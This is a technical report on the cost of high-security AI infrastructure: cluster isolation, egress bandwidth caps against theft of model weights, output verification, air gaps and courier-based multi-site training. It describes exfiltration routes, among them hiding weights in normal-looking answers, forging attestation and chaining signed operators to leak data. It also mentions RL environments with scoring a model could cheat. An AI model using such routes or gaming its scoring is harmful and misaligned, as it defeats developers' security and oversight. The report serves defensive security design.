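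The experiments used ordinary CPU machines, which many small jobs can share. Li and colleagues found that almost all jobs at Alibaba now take whole GPUs, so packing small jobs together has little benefit there. Lending reserved capacity to batch jobs still works with GPUs, but a security boundary could prevent it. The experiments also used data from a single moment, so they didn't measure the daily cycle. They excluded the extra room that Google keeps for growth, failures and unexpected load, and each separate cluster would need some extra room of its own.

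### Lending GPUs at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Runway

*DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a repost of an account by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, describes the company's inference service over 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. The service used an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight H800 GPUs. At night, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

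If a security boundary had prevented this, DeepSeek would have had to keep all 278 servers for inference around the clock:

**U = 278 / 226.75 = 1.23**

If DeepSeek ran inference on a dedicated cluster, the servers it could no longer lend to other work would come to about 9,800 GPU-hours a day. At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, they would add about $19,700 to a daily bill of $87,072. These figures cover one day at one company. Peak demand may also have exceeded the peak server count, because DeepSeek used every available server for inference at busy times.

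Li and colleagues analyzed six months of records from 155,410 Alibaba GPUs. High-priority jobs, which have guaranteed capacity, occupied 68% of the GPUs on average. Alibaba also sells idle capacity at a discount to low-priority jobs, which the scheduler may interrupt when a high-priority job needs the machines. High- and low-priority jobs together occupied 93%. For the H800, one of the most powerful chips in the cluster, adding low-priority jobs raised the share from 55% to 87%.

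If a developer moved only the guaranteed jobs to an isolated cluster and their occupancy stayed at 68%, U would be 93/68, or 1.37. That is close to a worst case, since some interruptible work would probably move too. Almost all of Alibaba's interruptible work is batch inference, such as evaluating models and generating data, and a developer could run much of it in a hardened cluster. This batch work matters more than training for using GPUs that would otherwise be idle at night, since Alibaba's departments requested fewer GPUs at night for both training and inference.

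Runway's results suggest a similar scale. Kafonek and Dorsey (2026) report in *No Idle GPUs* that lending idle reserved GPUs to other teams raised utilization by more than 20 percentage points. In their example, three teams have reserved 152 GPUs and are using 88, and interruptible jobs can borrow the other 64 until those teams want them back. These results are Runway's own, and the company doesn't give the starting utilization or explain how it measured the increase.

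| Change | Basis | U |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 small jobs in ten pools instead of one | Square-root rule, β = 1 | 1.02 |
| 100 large jobs in ten pools instead of one | Square-root rule, β = 1 | 1.20 |
| Production services and batch jobs in separate cells | Verma and colleagues, simulation | 1.20–1.30 |
| Inference alone, with servers for the daily peak | DeepSeek's servers over one day | 1.23 |
| Guaranteed jobs without interruptible ones | Li and colleagues, six-month average | 1.37 |

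### How to read low utilization figures

Many studies report GPU utilization far below these levels. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) cites a survey by the cloud-software company Cast AI that found average utilization of 5% in more than 23,000 business clusters, and a review that puts Alibaba, Microsoft and other large operators at 25–50%. *From Detection to Recovery* gives a median of about 52% for Microsoft's clusters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of all jobs on a university cluster with 319 GPUs used, on average, less than 5% of the GPU's computing cores.

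These figures mostly measure how much of a GPU a job uses while holding it, which U leaves out. At Alibaba, for example, jobs held 93% of the GPUs, but the median online inference task used only 6% of its GPUs' computing cores. *Valve* (2026) attributes such low use to bursts in user requests, for which operators keep extra GPUs ready. A job wastes about as much capacity in a hardened cluster as in a shared one, so this waste largely cancels out of the ratio.

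Interactive work also wastes capacity, because GPUs sit idle while researchers think and type. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved for notebooks, in which researchers write and test code step by step, were idle more than 81% of the time. Zhang and Liao found that in 52.7% of about 40 million job records from Alibaba's cluster, the job never became ready to run. They counted records rather than hours, so a job that failed within a minute counts as much as one that held its GPUs for a week.

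### The frontier developers' own clusters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear to have published utilization figures for their AI clusters, so DeepSeek's account is the closest evidence. Even Alibaba's records leave out the pre-training of the largest models, which Li and colleagues say typically runs on dedicated clusters.

Frontier developers already reserve huge clusters for themselves, which is a good reason to doubt the higher values of U. A training run that fills 50,000 GPUs for three months doesn't share them with other jobs, whether or not the cluster is hardened. If the developer moves the whole cluster into a hardened building, U for that run is 1. The comparison with a perfectly shared cloud is therefore wrong for much of a frontier developer's computing. Many companies also keep separate clusters for ordinary reasons. Runway, for example, separates research from production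 so that a faulty experiment can't take down the service its customers use.

Dividing a developer's own fleet into separate clusters leaves extra capacity idle, and the amount depends on which workloads share a cluster. In the SL5 draft, training and internal inference share the weight enclave, so training could use the GPUs that inference frees at night. A developer that served customers from a separate cluster could not use that cluster's idle GPUs for training.

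Suppose a developer's work would fill 100,000 GPUs on average, and public inference takes 30,000 of them. With DeepSeek's ratio of peak to average, inference needs about 36,800 GPUs at its peak. If no other work can use the spare GPUs at quiet times, the developer needs 6,800 more GPUs, a 6.8% increase. U is then about 1.07 for the whole fleet and 1.23 for inference alone.

Lending is difficult in both directions. Sensitive jobs may not run on less protected machines. Ordinary research jobs would bring untested code into the enclave, which the SL5 draft forbids. (The separate question of work that stalls while it waits for approval belongs with air gaps.)

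A developer with more work than chips may still keep every GPU busy. This fits the SL5 draft's main case, a company close to fully automated AI research, which could always run more experiments or generate more training data. U would then be close to 1, but the chips might be doing less valuable work than the developer would have chosen without the boundary, and utilization figures don't include that loss. Idle time between large training runs is easier to measure. If the enclave has nothing to run for one week a year, the cost per useful hour rises by about 2%.

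### Moving machines between security levels

If jobs can't move between the secure enclave and the ordinary research cluster, a developer could move machines instead, giving a rack to the enclave for a large training run and returning it afterwards. The nearest published figures are for Runway's separate clusters, which have no such security requirements. Removing a server from one cluster and rebuilding it in the other takes 20 to 60 minutes, according to Dorsey and Kafonek. Runway therefore moves GPUs on a fixed schedule, ahead of expected demand, and lends them only to jobs that can tolerate interruption. Even within one cluster, recovering borrowed GPUs can take 20 to 30 minutes, which Dorsey and Kafonek attribute to slow shutdowns.

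Moving a rack between security levels takes more steps. Before a rack leaves the enclave, staff have to clear the memory of its GPUs and servers and wipe or replace its disks, all of which might hold weights. Before a rack enters, they have to reinstall signed firmware, verify every device by attestation, and connect the rack to the inner network. Nobody appears to have published how long this takes for AI hardware.

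The rack does no useful work during either transfer, so the table shows the share of a loan that the two transfers would use up. The 24-hour figure is an assumption for a move that includes inspection by staff.

| Time for each transfer | Loan of 8 hours | Loan of a week | Loan of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 24 hours | Impossible | 29% | 7% |

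With one-hour transfers and eight-hour loans, DeepSeek's U of 1.23 would fall to about 1.05. With 24-hour transfers, the developer could not lend capacity overnight and could only adjust to slower changes, such as the end of a training run.

Attestation also can't show that nobody has altered a machine's circuit board, which matters when the machine comes from a less protected place. A spy who used the TEE.fail memory attack on a rack in an ordinary data center might be able to forge the rack's attestation reports after it moved into the enclave. A developer worried about state attackers would want to physically inspect returning hardware, or lend it only to areas with the same guards and building rules.

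The second option is possible under the SL5 draft, because racks could move between the weight enclave and the wider SL5 network without leaving the secure building. Moving a rack to or from an ordinary commercial site would mean disconnecting its power and cooling, transporting it and inspecting it on arrival, so a developer would probably do this only once or twice in the rack's life.

At lower security levels, a developer can avoid idle capacity by keeping its machines in one pool and using confidential computing to separate the jobs. Confidential computing slows large-model inference with patched software by roughly 2–8%, much less than the 23% that DeepSeek's inference would lose without lending. The saving disappears once the developer also requires separate networks.

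## Outbound bandwidth limits on systems that hold model weights

Even an isolated cluster has to send out its results, and an attacker who controls a machine inside could try to send the weights out the same way. An outbound bandwidth limit, also called an egress limit, caps how much data per second may leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are much larger than a model's answers, a cap can leave room for the answers and still make copying out the weights take months. Such a cap is a small burden for a company that uses its model mainly for its own research, but a company that serves millions of customers would have to shut down most of its service to stay under it.

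### Minimum copy time

The strength of a cap depends on one ratio:

**minimum copy time = size of the weights / cap**

Copying 1 terabyte of weights through an outbound cap of 1 gigabyte per second takes at least 17 minutes. At 1 megabyte per second it takes at least 11.6 days, and stretching it to 100 days requires a cap of about 116 kilobytes per second. These minimum times hold even if the attacker controls every computer behind the cap, as long as he can't alter the cap and has to use the network. Greenblatt (2024) gave an early detailed account of the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He hoped that a low enough limit would leave physical entry to the data center as the only way to take the weights.

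The minimum time that stealing the weights should take depends on how fast defenders react and how fast models age. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that defenders can't stop a theft that finishes before they respond, but have a chance to stop one that takes days or weeks. A theft that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth much. A minimum of 100 days gives defenders time to react and lets the model age considerably.

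The cap has to apply to the combined traffic of all machines that hold the weights. If a developer allowed 116 kB per second to each of 10,000 servers, the servers together could send 1 TB in 14 minutes. The formula should also use the smallest usable size of the weights. A commenter on Rinberg's blog post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) cites Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. Those parameters take up 3 TB at 8 bits each and 1.5 TB at 4 bits each, so the cap should be based on 1.5 TB.

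Stealing the weights would usually take longer than the minimum time, because a thief who filled the whole link would leave no room for customers' answers. Another commenter asked whether someone wouldn't notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A cap has to cover the daily peak, so some bandwidth is free at other times. At DeepSeek, the average number of inference servers was 82% of the peak. If traffic followed the same pattern and the cap matched the peak, sending the weights through the unused 18% would take more than five times the minimum.

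### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic announced outbound limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security standard. When a system uses an unusual amount of bandwidth, security software can block the traffic. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the limits among more than 100 new controls. Most of the others follow established practice, but the company called this one "more unique", experimental and preliminary.

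Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, which suggests that they weren't yet that low. It doesn't state the cap or its cost in these documents. To set the limits, staff had to find out which data was leaving the company's internal systems, and Anthropic says that, as a side benefit, this improved detection and response. The amount of mapping work doesn't grow with the number of GPUs. Anthropic also sees the limits as preparation for cutting the weights off from outside networks, if that becomes necessary. The ASL-3 standard does not cover state hackers who specifically target the company.

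Anthropic employees have since co-written two studies on how to operate under tighter limits, including the 2025 work on verification. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends a related design in which applications reach the model only through a narrow, hardened interface, where the developer detects or prevents theft.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than either. It requires hardware to enforce the cap at the boundary of the weight enclave, so that the cap holds even if an attack goes undetected or defeats every other control. It also calls for bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and tests of whether data can get out. Data that leaves the enclave reaches only the wider SL5 network, which is also protected. The cap applies to the developer's own transfers too, and copies of the weights for another site must travel on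 encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues set no specific bandwidth cap in their draft and list the thresholds as an open question. Each organization would choose its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it fears. The draft's main assumption is that protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If that is false, the organization needs other controls.

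### How many servers fit under the cap

A token of English text is about four characters, or 4 bytes. Suppose an eight-GPU server produces 5,700 tokens per second. That is a little over twice what Asad and Grunseid measured for MiniMax-M2.7 with only 32 simultaneous requests, so it is plausible for a busier server. The server then sends out 22,800 bytes, or about 23 kB, per second, and the 100-day cap of 116 kB per second has room for five such servers. Larger fleets send out the equivalent of the weights much sooner:

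| Servers running the model | Text sent out per second | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 114 kB | 102 days |
| 227 (DeepSeek's average on the day it described) | 5.2 MB | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 | 22.8 MB | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 228 MB | 73 minutes |

The cap can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so the last column also shows the longest that a cap can make copying the weights take without cutting off the fleet's own users. These times are proportional to the size of the weights. The 100-day cap has room for the traffic of about 25 servers if the weights are 5 TB, but only half a server if they are 100 GB, and a model that small would also produce more tokens per server.

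A cap therefore adds nothing to the cost of computing until traffic reaches it, then blocks the excess. A developer with ten servers behind the example cap could deliver only half of their output, so each delivered token would cost twice as much.

Estimates of actual traffic are rough, but they all put large services far above the cap. Rinberg guessed that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day and that a frontier model has about 1 TB of weights, which gives a minimum copy time of one day. He based the traffic figure on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, but miscalculated its traffic. A trillion tokens per day at 2 bytes each is 2 TB, not the 500 GB he gives. With his other assumptions unchanged, OpenAI would produce about 4 TB a day and the minimum copy time would be six hours. The commenter who cited the Grok figures started from Google's token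 counts and estimated 1–10 TB of output per data center per day. With weights of 1–10 TB, the minimum copy time would be between 2.4 hours and 10 days.

Greenblatt had expected a better ratio. He argued that if customers used a model for far more tokens than it was trained on, the developer would gain more by training a better model. Under the training rule he used, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so he thought lifetime output and the number of parameters might be similar. But he also allowed inference to exceed training by a factor of 10 or 100, or 200 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of these are prompt tokens, which don't have to leave the data center, but the conclusion still holds only if actual use is well below his upper limit.

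Greenblatt's worked example assumed that GPT-6 would have 100 TB of weights and would write a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth. The books would take up 10 TB at an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, or 100 TB, as much as the weights, at 1 bit per token. An experiment by Fabien Roger, which Greenblatt included, got below 1 bit per token with small models but was unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. In 2024 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that a cap could cheaply force thieves to attack the building, and about 60% that it would at least be a useful line of defense. Weights of 100 TB now look far too high, since the 6 trillion parameters Musk gave for Grok-5 would take up 3 to 6 TB. Greenblatt later wrote that the trend towards smaller models had made his proposal somewhat less compelling.

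The example cap is much less restrictive for research use. Rinberg asked roughly 20 colleagues in AI safety how much they used models, and estimated that their requests and coding agents together produced 5 gigabytes of output per week. That is about 8 kB per second, so the cap would serve 14 such groups, or about 280 people, without compression.

That estimate may not carry over to the automated AI research that the SL5 draft is meant to cover. AI agents would work around the clock, and because their experiments run outside the enclave, every command they wrote would cross the boundary. A thousand servers doing this would send out 1 TB in 12 hours. A tight cap adds little overhead to internal use only if most of what the model writes stays inside the enclave.

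### Keeping data inside the enclave

The draft mainly proposes moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Training and fine-tuning already run there, so the data that GPUs exchange doesn't count against the cap, and the same goes for research on the model's internal workings. Moving systems into the enclave uses no extra GPU-hours, but it makes more machines hard to share with other jobs.

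Processing results inside the system saves a great deal of bandwidth. Suppose a developer tests its model on 10,000 questions and each answer has 1,000 tokens. The answers total 40 megabytes, which would take about six minutes to send under the example cap. If a program inside the system grades them, only a 10 kB table of scores needs to leave, which takes a tenth of a second. The grading requires computing, but the developer would have to do it anyway.

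Withholding reasoning text adds even less overhead. Many models generate a long chain of reasoning before a short answer, and users usually don't need to receive it. If nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, the example cap has room for 50 servers instead of five. The GPUs do the same work. Storing the reasoning would take only about 1.8 gigabytes per server per day, but staff who want to read it for debugging or monitoring would have to work inside the enclave or rely on summaries.

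Thiergart and colleagues also suggest sending only high-level experiment plans out of the enclave and having less capable models outside carry them out. A 2,000-token plan takes up 8 kB, so the cap would allow about 1.25 million plans a day. The developer pays to run the weaker model and has to deal with its mistakes. One commenter on Rinberg's post thought this division of work might save money, because the expensive model would write as few tokens as possible.

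If a server streams each token to the user in its own packet, standard internet headers add about 40 bytes to every 4 bytes of text, and the example cap would cover only half of one server's traffic. Greenblatt suggests sending about ten tokens at a time, grouping many users' answers into one message, and writing a custom network protocol with very short headers. These changes would take one-time engineering work and slightly delay responses to users.

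### Compression and shorter answers

Compression can greatly shrink text before it leaves the system. The best methods use a small language model shared by the sender and receiver. At each position in the answer, the small model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and arithmetic coding uses fewer bits for likelier tokens. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The receiver uses the small model to recover the exact text. The small model can be public, so it needs no protection.

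*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations, with the open model Mistral-7B as the small model. Compression reduced the conversations to 18% of their size as token IDs, the numbers that identify each token in the vocabulary. Training a separate set of LoRA weights for each of ten topics, such as code or business, reduced this to 9% when the set matched the topic, and to 10% when a program chose the set from the user's prompt alone. The common compression program gzip reached only 77% by the same measure.

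They also had the model rewrite its answer as briefly as possible before compressing it. On competition math problems the result was 3.9% of the original size, compared with 7.3% for compression alone. If a token number takes 17 bits, the example cap has room for these numbers of servers:

| Form in which answers leave | Bits per original token | Servers under the 100-day cap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 | 5 |
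| Token numbers | 17 | 10 |
| Compressed with a general small model | 3.1 | 53 |
| Compressed with weights matched to the topic | 1.5 | 106 |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed (math problems) | 0.7 | 245 |

The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because the math answers were easier to compress than ordinary conversations. Mass serving is still far from feasible. A cap high enough for 10,000 servers would let a full copy of the weights out in about 25 hours with topic-matched compression, or in about two and a half days with brief rewrites.

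Most of the computing for lossless compression happens on the receiving side. The sender can run the small model over a finished answer in a single pass, but the receiver has to recover the text one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues do not report the GPU time. A pessimistic estimate is that decompressing the output of one frontier server would take about three GPUs, based on Asad and Grunseid's tests, which reached 1,772 tokens per second on one B200 with a model of similar size. Those tests ran only eight simultaneous requests, and larger batches would reduce the number of GPUs considerably. The receiving GPUs can be outside the enclave, where they cost less.

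Both sides also have to compute exactly the same probabilities. GPUs don't always produce identical results, because the order of additions can vary and affects rounding. One small mismatch can make the rest of the text unreadable. The developer would need to run the same software in the same way on both sides, which might be slower.

The brief rewrites were about a quarter as long as the originals, so generating them inside the enclave adds about 25% to output tokens, plus one pass to read each original. Generating ten rewrites and choosing the most compressible lowered the size only from 3.9% to 3.4%, and would raise total output tokens from 1.25 to 3.5 times the original answer, so it makes sense only where bandwidth is far scarcer than GPUs. Selecting answers by compressibility kept accuracy within a few percentage points on the researchers' math and coding tests, but they didn't check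 clarity or completeness.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per response. A small model outside the enclave drafts a solution and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, which the large model answers. The questions don't have to leave the enclave, because the large model's server can run a copy of the small model to generate the same questions. The example cap would allow more than 90,000 of these ten-bit responses per second.

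The quality is much less impressive. On problems that Claude Haiku got wrong and a stronger Claude model got right, the method fixed 23–72% on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. When Haiku answered its own questions in a control experiment, it achieved most of the gain on the easier tests. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku alone fixed 6.5%, and the large model's answers raised this to 7.9%. The large model had the correct solution while it answered, which it wouldn't have in real use. Rinberg calculates in his post that the method would extend a one-day minimum copy time to 250 days if it worked every time, but says it is not ready for production.

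Rinberg and colleagues propose a layered system in which the most capable model sends only short answers to a weaker model, which writes the text for the user. They note that this helps only if stealing the weaker model would be much less dangerous than stealing the most capable one.

### Checking that outputs are genuine

Output checking supplements a bandwidth cap by limiting how much of the outgoing data can be anything other than the model's real answers. Without it, an attacker who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) observe that a model's answer is almost fully determined by the prompt, the settings and the random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. In their experiments, rounding differences between runs could have changed only about 2% of tokens.

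The developer records each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server runs a trusted copy of the model on a random sample of these records and calculates how likely each token was. If an answer contains tokens that the real model would hardly ever have produced, the security team investigates.

Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, answers that passed the check could hide less than 0.5% of the information that unchecked text could, so undetected theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200 days. By the same factor, the 73 minutes for 10,000 servers would become about ten days, which is enough time for a security team to act but well short of 100 days. Nobody has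 published such a test on a frontier model, whose outputs may vary more between runs because the model is spread over many GPUs.

Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens in one pass, as a model does when reading a prompt. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this has three to five times the throughput of writing tokens one by one. With a factor of four, checking every answer would add about 25% to the computing for requests with short prompts. If prompts are 20 times as long as answers, the ratio Rinberg estimated for his colleagues, the extra computing rises to almost 90% because the checking server must also reread the prompts.

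A developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. One terabyte of text per day is 500 million messages of 2 kB each. If 1% of them were malicious, a sample of 100,000 messages, or 0.02%, would contain about 1,000 malicious ones. Even checking 1% of all messages would raise S by less than 0.01. The checking servers also hold the weights, so they need the same protection as the servers they check.

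False alarms could cost more than the GPUs. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. With 10,000 servers and a 1% sample, the checker would examine 570,000 tokens per second and wrongly flag about 5,700 of them at a 1% rate, or 57 at 0.01%. The security team would have to combine the scores by user, request or machine before anyone reviewed them, and the researchers let each company choose how to group them.

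The guarantee also assumes that the checking server and the logs are trustworthy, nobody can predict which answers the server will check, every outgoing message belongs to a recorded request, and data can leave only through the network. The researchers tested the method only with ordinary token-by-token generation. Many companies speed up generation by letting a small model draft several tokens at once, and they would have to adapt the check or give up that speed. The check also catches faulty hardware and software errors that change a model's answers, so a developer may want it even without a tight bandwidth cap.

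## Air gaps and separated sites

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave the weight enclave. Under the SL5 draft, the larger network that contains the enclave is also air-gapped, meaning it has no outside network connection. These isolation rules use little compute themselves, but they add overhead when GPUs sit idle waiting for approved code, a repair or new data. That idle time belongs in U. The rules also make it very hard to train one model across several sites.

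### The layout and its rules

Thiergart and colleagues allow the outer SL5 network, which surrounds the weight enclaves, to cover several data centers and offices. Engineers write code on this network, which also runs less sensitive models.

An ordinary AI data center constantly exchanges data with the outside. Guo and Tomlinson note that its storage systems fetch training data from elsewhere, applications look up documents and live databases while a model answers, and AI agents exchange data with external systems. An air gap ends all these live exchanges, although staff can still bring files in by hand.

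An air gap also cuts a cluster off from outside services that keep it running. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI closed many of its research systems' routes to the internet but kept some for performance metrics, logs and logins, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI later had AI agents attack these services, and the agents found flaws in nearly all of them that gave limited internet access. A developer with an air gap has to run its own versions of such services inside it, which is mostly a fixed cost.

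| Rule in the SL5 draft | Work that stops or waits | When GPUs stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Live web access, remote support from vendors | While staff bring in an urgent update |
| Only tested and signed code in the enclave | Every change to training or serving software | While a failed job waits for an approved fix |
| No interactive coding in the enclave | Debugging on the machine that failed | While engineers reproduce the fault elsewhere |
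| Screening of all incoming data | New datasets, outside code, test questions | If a run uses up its approved data |
| Escorts for visitors | Repairs by vendors | Until an escort and an inspected part are available |
| One facility per enclave | Training one model at several sites | While drives travel between sites |

### Failed jobs and signed code

After most hardware failures, the training software restarts from its last saved state on a spare server, using the same signed program. A software fault takes longer to fix because engineers can't debug it on the failed machine. They have to write the fix outside the enclave, and the new version has to pass testing and human review before anyone signs it.

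The signing rule applies even to operators, the small programs that a GPU runs for single tasks such as a matrix multiplication. A researcher who invents a faster operator can try it on a less sensitive model in the outer network, but can't use it on a protected model until it is signed.

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how long approval takes. The share of time a cluster would lose depends on how often a run stops for a software fix and how long each fix waits:

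| Time for each approval | One stop per 30 days | One stop per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 8 hours | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 days | 10% | 43% |

Leaving 10,000 GPUs idle for eight hours wastes 80,000 GPU-hours, or $160,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A developer can avoid much of this by keeping another approved job ready to run, signing diagnostic tools in advance, and testing changes at small scale in the outer network. These precautions work less well for faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs run together. Measurements may come from Thiergart's team, which is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, according to the AI safety research program MATS.

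Even if every operator is signed, an attacker who controls the host computer could run approved operators in an unapproved order to move secret data out. The draft suggests that firmware could check the sequence, or that developers could fuse many operators into larger programs and verify that these don't leak. Fusing takes more engineering work but reduces the number of commands the CPU sends. Each command took at least 12 microseconds longer in Asad and Grunseid's confidential computing tests, so fused programs might avoid some of that delay.

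### Repairs and updates

Only staff at the draft's highest clearance level may enter the secure area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A vendor's technician therefore needs a continuous escort. The vendor can't log in remotely, and its technician can't ask a colleague for help over video because the draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from these areas. Replacement parts need inspection before use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, so the site has to keep a stock of inspected spares.

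Slower repairs mainly increase the number of spare servers needed. If 1% of servers are normally out of service and repairs take twice as long, about 2% will be out, and the developer needs about 1% more servers to do the same work. The escorts add to staff costs, and a shortage of them at night or on weekends would also lengthen repairs.

Staff also have to carry each new version of the firmware and other software into the site, test it and restart the servers. Ordinary clusters restart for updates too, so the extra idle time is small if the developer tests new versions while the old ones keep running. But if a supplier announces a serious security flaw, the developer has to either run vulnerable software during the tests or stop the machines.

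### Incoming data

Under the draft, anything a model might read counts as external data, including training text, prompts, code, configuration files and video. This data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors then check it for poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to change a model's behavior, and for text written to bypass a model's safety training. Flagged material goes into quarantine, where people review all or a sample of it.

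Running a model over a dataset once takes about a third as much computing as training it on that data, because the backward pass in training takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Screening the data with a detector one-hundredth the size of the trained model would therefore use about 0.3% as much computing as the training run. Under the draft, developers would also record which version of the detector screened which data, so that they can screen it again when detectors improve. Each new screening would add another 0.3%.

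Human review is the tighter limit. If the detector flags one in a thousand of a dataset's billion documents, reviewers have a million to read. At one minute each, that is nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working for a year. The draft allows stricter thresholds for riskier data, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so developers would accept the delay for incomplete protection.

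Screening delays needn't leave GPUs idle if the developer collects its data months before a training run. They matter more in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. RL needs a steady supply of new tasks and of software environments to run them in. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide on each flagged one.

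In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software and the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. Anthropic did this to improve training quality. The freeze didn't involve an air gap, and Anthropic doesn't report any idle GPUs. But its experience suggests that human review can become a bottleneck even when a company screens its own material.

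### One facility for each enclave

The draft confines each weight enclave to a single physical facility. A developer may have enclaves at several sites, but may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the bandwidth cap has to travel between them on encrypted drives. For 1 terabyte of weights, the difference is enormous:

| Method | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|
| Network link at 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |
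| Encrypted drive, with a courier who takes 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Network path under the 100-day cap (116 kB per second) | 100 days |

The rule exists because an attacker who took over a fast link between two enclaves could also copy the model in about 20 seconds.

A courier is a reasonable way to move large amounts of data occasionally. A trip that carries 100 terabytes in four hours averages about 56 gigabits per second. A developer that wants to use a finished model at a second site needs one delivery per version, and a four-hour delay hardly matters for a model that stays in use for months.

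Backups are less convenient at an air-gapped site. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that a checkpoint, the saved state from which a training run can restart, is also a portable copy of the model. Off-site checkpoints would therefore have to go by courier too. If a fire destroyed the building, the developer would lose all training done since the last drive left.

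### Training across several sites

If two sites train a trillion-parameter model by data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and must send its gradients to the other after every step. In 16-bit numbers, the gradients are 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds to send over one 400-gigabit-per-second link and less time over several links. If couriers carried the gradients on drives instead and each delivery took four hours, deliveries alone would add more than four and a half years to a run of 10,000 steps.

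The sites would have to exchange gradients far less often. Thiergart and colleagues mention the speculative possibility of RL training in which the sites synchronize their gradients once a day on physical media. With 30-second steps, each site would take 2,880 steps between exchanges. If the GPUs waited four hours for the drives after every 24 hours of training, the run would take 17% longer. The GPUs could keep training while the drives travel, but each site would then receive the other's gradients hours late. The two copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and the developer might need more steps to reach the same quality. The draft doesn't estimate how many more.

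RL might suit this arrangement better than other training because much of its computing goes into generating attempts, which only requires a copy of the weights. A second site could generate attempts with yesterday's weights and send the attempts back as text. The model would learn from attempts by a slightly older version of itself. A thousand of the eight-GPU servers used as the example for bandwidth caps would generate about 2 terabytes of text a day, which is far above the cap but fits on a single drive.

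The draft warns that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint" and lists the problem among its three main open questions. Thiergart and colleagues ask for creative ways to train under the courier rule and for evidence on whether a long-distance network connection could be secure enough to replace couriers.

Without such a solution, the largest site limits the largest run. A developer with 100,000 GPUs spread equally over five sites could keep all of them busy with separate models, so U need not rise. But a run that would take three months on all 100,000 GPUs would take 15 months at one site, even if a smaller cluster were just as efficient, so the overhead is a 12-month delay. Very large sites would reduce the delay, and Google's plans for up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs in one place suggest that some developers could have such sites. However, the draft leaves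 unclear whether a campus of several buildings counts as one facility.

### Encryptors between sites

The outer SL5 network may connect sites directly through inline encryptors, devices at each site's boundary that encrypt everything leaving and decrypt everything arriving. The draft requires at least two in series from different manufacturers, following a US National Security Agency (NSA) practice called the "Rule of Two". The second device encrypts the first's output, so a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. Each needs validation at Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for encryption equipment. The NSA certifies stronger devices, but only the government and its contractors can get them.

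A pair of encryptors is as fast as its slower member. Most traffic on the outer network, such as code, messages and experiment results, needs little bandwidth, so this is unlikely to matter much. It would matter if the task force dropped the courier rule and let enclaves exchange gradients over encrypted links. To send 2 terabytes in five seconds, the two sites in the example would need 3.2 terabits per second in each direction. The number of devices depends on the speed of each one:

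| Speed of one encryptor | Parallel lines needed | Encryptors at the two sites together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 320 | 1,280 |
| 100 gigabits per second | 32 | 128 |
| 400 gigabits per second | 8 | 32 |

A connection of 3.2 terabits per second is small for a training cluster, since four GPUs with 800-gigabit network cards could fill it.

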